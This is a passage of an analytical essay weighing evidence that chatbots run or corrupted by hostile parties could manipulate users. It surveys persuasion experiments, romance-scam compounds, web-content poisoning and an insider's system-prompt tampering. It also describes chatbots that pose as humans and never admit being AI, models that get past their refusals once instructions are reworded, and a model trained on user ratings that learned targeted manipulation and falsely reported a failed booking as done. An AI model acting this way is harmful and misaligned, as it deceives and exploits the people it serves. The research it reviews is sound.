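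If a hostile party runs or takes over a chatbot that people already use, however, every new user is exposed, and the number of victims grows with the audience. A larger audience may also attract more criminals, which would raise the share of chatbot users who are exposed. The first premise therefore supports the argument mainly for chatbots that people choose to open, and much less for fraudsters who use a chatbot to write to strangers.

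An average of 1 in 10,000 can also hide large differences between years. With a billion users, 100,000 people could meet a hostile chatbot every year, or nothing could happen for nine years and then somebody could gain control of a service with a million users in the tenth. The expected number of victims is the same, but in the second case the statistics would look reassuring for nine years before the attack.

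### The cost of reaching people

Bengio and colleagues observe that getting content to people often costs more than producing it, which is a serious objection to the idea that cheap text leads to mass manipulation. CounterCloud, for example, produced disinformation cheaply but had no readers. A propagandist still needs attentive followers and accounts that platforms don't delete, and cheaper language models don't provide either.

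The objection is weaker for chatbots because users come to them. The widower opens the app himself, so the operator spends nothing to get his attention that evening. But somebody first had to persuade him to install it. A criminal who launches a new companion app must compete for users with well-funded companies, and may spend far more on advertising than on the model. Taking over an established service would avoid that expense, but it requires a break-in, a bribe or a change of owner. The criminal still pays for distribution, but only once, when winning or capturing an audience, and not for every message.

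Most people also use chatbots from a handful of large companies, which look for abuse and block accounts they link to known malicious actors. ChatGPT and Gemini together had 70.5% of the market for chatbot apps in early 2026, according to Apptopia data published by Fortune (2026), which leaves little of the market for a small hostile operator. A year earlier, however, the two had 83.8%, so the share held by all other chatbots has nearly doubled, from about 16% to 30%. Much of that share belongs to chatbots from other big firms, such as Elon Musk's Grok, rather than to hostile operators.

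App figures also exclude people who use a model through another company's product. Rijo reports that Google's traffic from outside developers' software rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Much of this traffic isn't conversation, but when it is, another firm has written the chatbot's instructions. Google can check the traffic for abuse, but it may know little about what that firm has told its users.

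People also don't have to use a large provider, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see what they do with it. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A criminal can therefore avoid monitoring quite easily, but still has to find an audience.

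Because so few companies provide chatbots, small abuses are harder to carry out, but a large one would do more damage. Someone inside a company with a billion users could affect millions of people by altering its chatbot's instructions in just 1% of conversations for a week. The company's own monitoring would help little if the people responsible for it were involved.

### How much manipulation have researchers found?

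As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory, or that it worked better than human-written material. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the posts that social media users saw flagged as misleading were classified as AI-generated.

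Chatbots may influence people less in real life than in experiments. A volunteer rating their agreement on a slider loses nothing by being wrong, but someone deciding whether to move their pension may lose it all and has good reason to hesitate. People outside the laboratory also hear competing views, which should limit the influence of any one source. This protection is weakest for isolated users, who may have nobody to contradict the chatbot. AI-written text can still succeed in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers' complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation if AI had written them. This was legitimate persuasion by letter, so it shows only that AI text can succeed when real money is at stake.

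The 1% figure is also a poor guide to chatbots. It covers public posts, which thousands of strangers can see and report, whereas normally only the user and the service provider can see a private conversation. The figure also depends on people recognising AI-written text. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants mistook a chatbot for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

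Victims may also not report what happened. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Someone who has told a chatbot about an affair has another reason not to give the transcript to the police. And someone steered towards a bad purchase by a chatbot with a covert goal may never learn there was anything to report.

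These replies explain why a real problem might produce few reports, but they are not evidence that the problem exists, because there would also be few reports if hostile chatbots were extremely rare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development keeps a database of incidents, and the number has risen since 2021. However, the database's category for generated content includes deepfake pornography and other fabrications, and the rise may partly reflect greater attention from journalists.

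Surveying a large sample of people would be better than waiting for reports. Researchers have already done this for another hidden harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that somebody had made fake intimate images of them. If one person in a hundred had encountered a hostile chatbot, a survey of that size would include about 160 of them, although those who never noticed wouldn't report it. At the invented rate of 1 in 10,000, it would include one or two exposed people and almost certainly nobody who had been harmed. The lack of systematic evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt claims of an epidemic, but a thousand seriously harmed people among a billion users could easily go unnoticed.

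## Better chatbots: do they change minds more effectively?

The argument's second premise is that chatbots can change people's minds and that more capable chatbots do so more effectively. Researchers usually test the first claim by measuring people's views before and after a conversation and comparing the change with that in a similar group who read something instead or chatted about a neutral topic. They have to repeat the experiment with many models of different sizes to test the second, which takes a very large number of volunteers.

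### Larger models

The biggest test so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

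The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. The largest was 11.8, for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is enough to move someone from 40 (mild disagreement) to just past the midpoint. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation that went into its initial training. To separate size from other differences, they took a set of open-weight models and gave them all the same conversational training. In this group, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in computation, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.25. The gain from increasing computation by a factor *k* is therefore:

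gain in points = 1.83 × log₁₀(*k*)

For a hundredfold increase in computation, log₁₀(*k*) is 2, so the gain would be about 3.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues give a slightly lower estimate of 3.2 because they include the commercial models. The average effect is 9.4 points, so either gain would make a chatbot between a third and two fifths more persuasive. That is a modest improvement for a hundred times the computation, and another gain of the same size would require a further hundredfold increase.

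Both figures also depend on the trend continuing beyond the largest models tested, which is uncertain. Among models whose own developers had trained them for conversation, the gain per tenfold increase was only 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no gain. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version.

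### Further training and the use of facts

What developers do after a model's initial training seems to matter more than its size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That difference is larger than the gain the researchers estimate from a hundredfold increase in computation, and there is no sign that OpenAI intended it.

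Hackenburg and colleagues also trained chatbots to persuade. They built a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would persuade the listener most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made the open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. One small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model or a large company's cooperation.

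The experiments also compared eight randomly assigned strategies. Offering plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than that instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

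Many of these claims were wrong. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. Overall, 81% were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and strategy would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be false.

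The falsehoods may be a side effect rather than the reason the chatbots persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a chatbot that makes many claims gets more of them wrong.

### Chatbots against skilled persuaders

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded from the evidence that AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing in experiments. A few months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that chatbots did better than experts. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, their partners tried to change their views on ten UK policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about something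 unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Lead of the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the average AI.

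The chatbots' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the chatbots write as briefly and slowly as a debater, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the chatbots had been more persuasive because they could say much more in the same conversation, not because they understood people better.

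The AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, higher than any single model achieved in 2025. Some of the difference comes from the design, because the 2026 experiments used ten issues instead of 707 and gave every model the facts-and-evidence strategy. To show how fast chatbots are improving, a study would have to test old and new models on the same issues with the same instructions.

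### Chatbots with a covert goal

A chatbot's aim is fairly obvious when it argues for a policy, but the widower's chatbot hides its aim. Four other studies come closer to his situation.

In experiments at Google DeepMind involving 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in one of three areas. In public policy, it argued for or against a proposal. In finance, it steered people towards a safe or a risky fund, and in health, towards one of two invented food supplements. One version of the chatbot was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read cards that were also one-sided, so the experiments tested what a chatbot adds to slanted information.

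The chatbot was most effective in finance. Both versions changed more people's minds about the funds than the cards did, and more people then staked a small bonus on their choice. In public policy, both versions also shifted more opinions and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but they did not significantly increase donations.

In health, by contrast, people who talked to the version that had only a goal were less likely than people who read the cards to become firmer in a preference they already held. The version with manipulative instructions did persuade more people to switch supplements, though. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model dull on medical subjects, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those subjects. The health cards, written as focus-group reviews, were also unusually convincing.

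The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only its goal, but it was no more persuasive on policy with those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

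Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. Most other experiments in this field recruited only British or American participants, so they are weak evidence about the countries where chatbot use has the most room to grow.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI assistant could steer people towards choices that would harm them. The 233 participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a product that might not exist. In the financial situations, participants moved to a harmful option in about 61% of cases after talking to an assistant with a covert goal, compared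 with 28% after talking to a neutral one (36% according to the paper's abstract). In the emotional situations, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference, and most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each group had only roughly 40 people and the losses were imaginary, but the gaps are large.

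In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen and colleagues, 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Giving the chatbot a harmful hidden incentive doubled the odds that someone would shift towards the harmful belief. If a fifth of people would have shifted anyway, that would raise the share to a third. Participants' beliefs moved by almost 16 points on average, but this figure does not measure manipulation, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim.

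The fourth study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When an ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot tried to sell them, 61.2% did, and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce that share.

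The chatbot was less persuasive, though, when the researchers told it to hide what it was doing. Only 40.7% of people then chose a sponsored book, which wiped out more than half of the gain from salesmanship, but the share who noticed any bias also fell from 22% to 15%. A fraudster who needs to stay hidden for months may have to settle for a weaker effect in each conversation than the headline figures suggest.

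### Manipulation learned from users' approval

In these experiments, somebody gave the chatbot its goal, but a chatbot can also learn to manipulate without being told to if its developer trains it to please its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with a small Llama model that had already gone through safety training. They repeatedly trained it on simulated users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its replies.

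Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful habits. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and when a flight booking failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about errors. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A tester posing as an ordinary user would probably not have noticed, and standard tests for sycophancy and abusive language often failed to detect the change. Adding more safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

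This harm was unintended and involved no real people. The researchers also made the vulnerable users easy to spot, with descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often commercial training does so.

Later results with real people are similar but much milder. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, training that rewarded replies for changing minds reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody had asked for falsehoods. The manipulative cues in 8.8% of Gemini's replies were also unrequested. A hostile operator could exploit this tendency by rewarding a chatbot for deposits or hours of use, without instructing it to manipulate anyone.

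### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments measured little more than opinions, but some also measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the comparison with professional fundraisers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21. So chatbots can get people to act and to give away small sums. These results don't show that chatbots can persuade someone to hand over a pension, but a fraudster who needs one success in a hundred needs a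 much smaller effect than those in the experiments.

The participants were also paid. In ordinary life, few people would spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that such conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. That is a good reason to doubt that a political campaign could shift a whole electorate this way. It is much less reassuring about people who already talk to a chatbot every evening without being paid. Even the paid participants in 2025 stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could have left after two and still collected their fee.

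None of the experiments included a second adviser who argued the other side, and some limited participants' access to other sources. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to look the books up online. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do when it is someone's only source of advice, as it may be for an isolated user. The effect also fades, though a fraudster who gets the money the same evening doesn't need it to last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

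The evidence on personalisation is mixed, so it only partly supports Rosenberg's warning about messages tailored to each individual. In the 2025 political experiments, giving the chatbot information about its listener made it only 0.43 points more persuasive, and no method of personalising added more than one point. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In the bookshop experiment, people chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot tailored its praise of those books to them, but the tailoring may not have been the cause.

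These results are evidence against the idea that a short profile makes a chatbot much more persuasive. They are less informative about the widower, who had confided in his chatbot for a year, because the political chatbots had only people's starting opinions, a few sentences explaining them and some basic facts such as age and party. A chatbot also adapts to what people say during the conversation, with or without a profile, which may be part of why dialogue works better than a written message.

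A more fundamental objection is that chatbots seem to persuade with information rather than tricks. If so, much of what these experiments measured may be rational persuasion, and a more persuasive chatbot might leave people better informed. This is partly right, so 9.4 points of attitude change can't be equated with 9.4 points of manipulation. But rational persuasion requires listeners to examine the claims they hear, and few can examine 37 in 14 minutes. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel they had been lied to.

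Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to make someone act. In the petition experiments, the facts-and-evidence strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, although it still raised them by 16 points. More generally, the strategies that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most action. Fraud depends on getting the victim to act, so the finding that facts work best may not apply to it. The figures on model size are based entirely on opinions, so they don't show whether larger models are better at getting people to hand over money.

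## Hostile control: who can turn a chatbot against a person

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers gave the chatbots covert goals. The argument's third premise is that people with bad intentions can do the same outside the laboratory. They have four main ways of doing it.

| Route | What the hostile party controls | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| An operator offers a chatbot with a covert goal | The system prompt | The chatbot is there to help |
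| A criminal has a chatbot pose as a human | A fake profile and the chatbot behind it | A new friend or partner is writing |
| Someone corrupts a chatbot that people already trust | The web pages it reads, or its instructions | It is the same chatbot as yesterday |
| A company exploits its own users | The whole product | The chatbot is good company |

### Operators with a covert goal

Anyone who can write a paragraph of instructions can write a system prompt, and several companies host chatbots that members of the public have set up this way. OpenAI's store has more than 3 million of them, according to *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). For that study, the researchers built 12 chatbots by combining three open-weight models with four system prompts. One prompt was benign. The second instructed the model to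 ask for personal details directly, and the third instructed it to help the user before asking. The fourth, called "reciprocal", instructed it to ask while offering sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people in similar situations. Each of the 502 participants chatted with one of the 12 about whatever they liked, and learned the real purpose of the study only afterwards.

All three malicious prompts drew out significantly more personal information than the benign one. More than 90% of people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% on a form that asked for personal data in return for a more personalised chat. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, but some also mentioned health conditions or income.

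The sympathetic chatbots collected less information than the two blunter kinds, but it was more reliable. People showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the chatbots that asked outright and a fifth of those with the chatbots that helped first. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbots, and people trusted them about as much as the benign ones. The researchers compared what participants told the chatbot with what they had told the recruitment company, and confirmed that 40 had given the chatbot false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the blunter chatbots, four to a sympathetic one and three to a benign one. A fraudster would probably prefer a few true answers from someone at ease to many doubtful ones.

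Such a chatbot is also easy to build. The models refused when Zhan and colleagues plainly asked them to collect personal data, but rewording the instructions overcame the refusals without retraining. The largest model obtained the most information, but the two small ones also worked, and models of that size can run on some phones.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone would have come to harm, since a person's age and hobbies are of little use by themselves. The researchers also recruited the people who used the chatbots, whereas a hostile operator who adds a chatbot to a store of 3 million has to get people to open it.

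### Chatbots that pose as people

Criminals can avoid that problem by writing to people first. In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer contacts someone through a dating site or a "wrong number" text message, spends weeks becoming their friend or partner, and then recommends an investment platform that the gang controls. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where much of this work takes place. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job, and 30 were managers, smugglers, money launderers or technical staff.

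One trafficked worker said he had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. His managers then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. Zhan's chatbots obtained much of this information from strangers in a single session.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust, almost entirely by text and often from scripts. The other 13% handled the money, the technology and the final push for payment. Gressel and colleagues conclude that a language model could take over most of the 87%. But that figure comes from a single division and describes jobs a model might do, not jobs AI already does.

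The gangs already use AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. A minority described small trials in which one worker used AI to keep several conversations going at once. None described a scam in which AI built the whole relationship. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model.

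This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier estimate that a year of nightly conversation costs far less with a chatbot than with a human caller, because the caller in that estimate earned a wage and spoke to one person at a time. A trafficked worker handles dozens of conversations at once, and the gang takes back much of his pay through fines and charges, including one worker's bill for "breathing seaside air". Models have also become cheaper since the interviews ended in 2025.

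Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build the trust these scams depend on. For seven days, 22 people texted two partners on WhatsApp, believing both were human. One was a chatbot that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that added typing delays and small mistakes. Both partners followed a friendly plan based on real scams, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of participants and the human persuaded 18%. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the chatbot, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive".

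Of the 22 people, ten installed the chatbot's app and four installed the human's. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 65% for the chatbot and 7% to 39% for the human, so the true difference could be small. The comparison was also not quite fair. The chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their jobs, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and those who stayed had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

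The result is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can keep up a false identity for a week with educated people who don't expect one, but weak evidence that chatbots do this better than professional criminals. We can also infer little from it about fraud losses, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

Users also couldn't count on the chatbot to disclose that it was an AI. The researchers told three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to play a human character, and none of them disclosed that it was an AI, even when asked repeatedly.

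The researchers also tested three tools that developers use to screen messages for harmful content. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, which stopped before any request for money, and experts checked a sample for realism. The tools flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the dialogues but correctly detected none of the scams. Every flag was a mistake, such as when one tool classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of dialogues from tax scams, which contain obvious threats.

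This test was hard because the tools checked one message at a time, and two of them were designed to detect abusive language, not fraud. A system that analyzed the whole conversation might do better. But even a careful human reader might find nothing wrong with the first week of a romance scam, because a fraudster's kind message can be identical to a friend's.

### Scams that OpenAI has found

A real case closely resembles these findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang, very probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. It then sent him to the messaging service Telegram, where human workers and automated replies continued the conversation. Finally, a "mentor"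 pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, using ChatGPT to help write and translate the messages.

OpenAI thinks the gang probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. It relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify their claims. The case shows that criminals have used a deceptive chatbot on real targets. But the chatbot had a limited role, because people handled the last stage, as in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, and OpenAI believes that targeted advertising did much to bring in the victims.

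OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers another Cambodian network, which combined romance, investment and gambling scams with threats from fake police officers. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some members used ChatGPT to create false identities and hold long romantic conversations. Others used it to record workers' debts and fines, so the people typing the messages may also have been victims of the gang.

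OpenAI can see what happens on its users' accounts, but not what a gang does with another company's model or with a model on the gang's own computers. It also decides which cases to publish. Both reports are therefore good evidence that this misuse exists, but they cannot show how common it is.

### Corrupting a chatbot that people already trust

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so an outsider can influence an answer by publishing pages that the chatbot is likely to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The sites publish millions of articles but attract few human readers, so some researchers think the articles are meant mainly for chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests.

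Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later in 2025, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of the answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They thought this happened mostly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about, and was not a sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the chatbots. Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

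The explanation matters less for the risk to individuals than it may seem. If chatbots repeat planted claims mainly when they lack better sources, propagandists will have trouble changing what chatbots say about a major war, which thousands of journalists cover. A fraudster will have less trouble, because nobody else has written about an investment fund he invented last month. If the widower asked an honest chatbot about the fund, it might find only the fraudster's own pages.

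Some influence campaigns also produce material that looks like research. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts in Russia promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel. The community's website contained copied academic work under false names and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people directly. But if a popular chatbot treated the index as a serious source, it could pass the rankings on to many more people.

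Someone inside the company can corrupt a chatbot much more directly, because one person with the right access can alter what it tells everyone. In May 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's widely used chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation.

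Users noticed the change to Grok quickly because it was crude and because Grok answers many questions publicly on the social network X. A careful insider would choose something less conspicuous, such as a slight preference for one bank in private conversations about pensions. In the bookshop experiment, only 15% of people noticed a bias when the chatbot had instructions to hide it. The Grok case shows that an insider can alter a chatbot in this way, but not how often anyone has done so without being noticed.

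### Companies that exploit their own users

A company already controls its chatbot's model, instructions and stored conversations, so it doesn't have to corrupt the chatbot to use it against people. The clearest evidence of a company's product working against its users comes from companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted that the user would miss something, and some described the character physically holding the user back.

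The researchers then tried these tactics on American adults in controlled chats. After people said goodbye, the most effective made them carry on up to 14 times as much as a neutral reply did. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics could also backfire on the company, since people who felt manipulated were more inclined to give up the app or criticise it to others.

Like the companion's goodnight reply discussed earlier, these farewells are manipulative but only borderline malicious, because no one can tell from the words alone what anyone at the companies intended or knew. One of the six apps showed no such tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

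The size of the harm is also uncertain. Most people lose little by staying in a chat another five minutes, but an experiment with ordinary adults in short chats can't measure the harm to isolated or dependent users. Now that the study is public, companies will find it harder to say they didn't know about the tactics, though they can still dispute the harm.

The makers of companion apps have already learned how to keep a lonely person talking, and a criminal who bought or broke into one of these apps would get both those methods and access to its users.

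### Propagandists and extremists

Among hostile actors, Pashentsev worries most about state-backed propagandists, and OpenAI caught several of them using ChatGPT in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably in China. One group wrote comments and made images that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

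The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that it hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. These people, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have written much of what the centre published.

The cases confirm that hostile states have access to good models and use them routinely. But in these cases, as in Pashentsev's older examples, the states used ChatGPT only as a writing tool, and the targets never talked to a chatbot.

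Extremist groups may already be using chatbots to recruit people. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held workshops with 43 experts on online harm between March 2024 and January 2025. Those who worked on violent extremism said that recruitment chatbots already existed and that extremists ran some of them. They worried about chatbots that imitate a celebrity or historical figure, form a relationship with someone and make violence seem more acceptable. One suggested that a movement could use a chatbot to keep speaking as a leader who had died.

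The experts also knew of ordinary chatbots that had encouraged people planning attacks, because the chatbots supported whatever the user wanted to do. That harm was unintended, but it suggests an extremist might not need to change an agreeable chatbot much. Kelley and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google, collected professional opinions and did not check cases. They give no count of recruitment chatbots and no evidence that one has recruited anybody. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for romance scams.

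### What open-weight models put out of reach

OpenAI's account bans and its models' refusals can't stop a hostile actor from using a capable model on its own computers. In one case from OpenAI's February report, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff ran AI models locally, most of them Chinese.

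The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

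If this continues, a safeguard that exists only in closed models will keep a new ability away from determined criminals for three to six months. Both indexes measure general ability, however, and don't directly measure skill at deceiving people. The gap may hardly matter for that skill, because Zhan's chatbots ran on open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and extra training made a small Llama model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Criminals who want a sympathetic chatbot can already download everything they need, and no company can recall the files.

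The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT even though free models were available, and most of them reached it through software that disguised their location. Their managers had forbidden Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. A gang that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid that risk, but it would need equipment and someone to maintain it. As long as criminals prefer the convenience of a commercial service, its provider can still catch some of them.

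### Criminals who manage without AI

Fraudsters emptied bank accounts long before chatbots existed, so it is unclear how much harm AI adds. In *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), Kinetz reports on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He was instructed to make each victim fall in love with him within four days. According to figures that Gressel and colleagues cite, scammers have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in four years, most of it from an industry that relied on human labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, not building new ones around it.

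This is a strong objection to counting every scam that involves ChatGPT as harm caused by AI. Suppose a worker can handle 30 conversations at once, and AI lets him handle 90. The gang could get rid of two thirds of its workers and still approach the same number of people. It would make more money and hold fewer people captive, but it wouldn't defraud any more people. If it kept all its workers, it could approach three times as many people. The trials with simultaneous conversations suggest that some gangs are interested in the second option, but nobody has measured which is more common.

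AI probably does add victims already, by helping scammers write in more languages. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they could now write fluently in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. A pensioner in Lisbon used to have some protection because few workers in a Myanmar compound could write convincing Portuguese, but that protection is disappearing.

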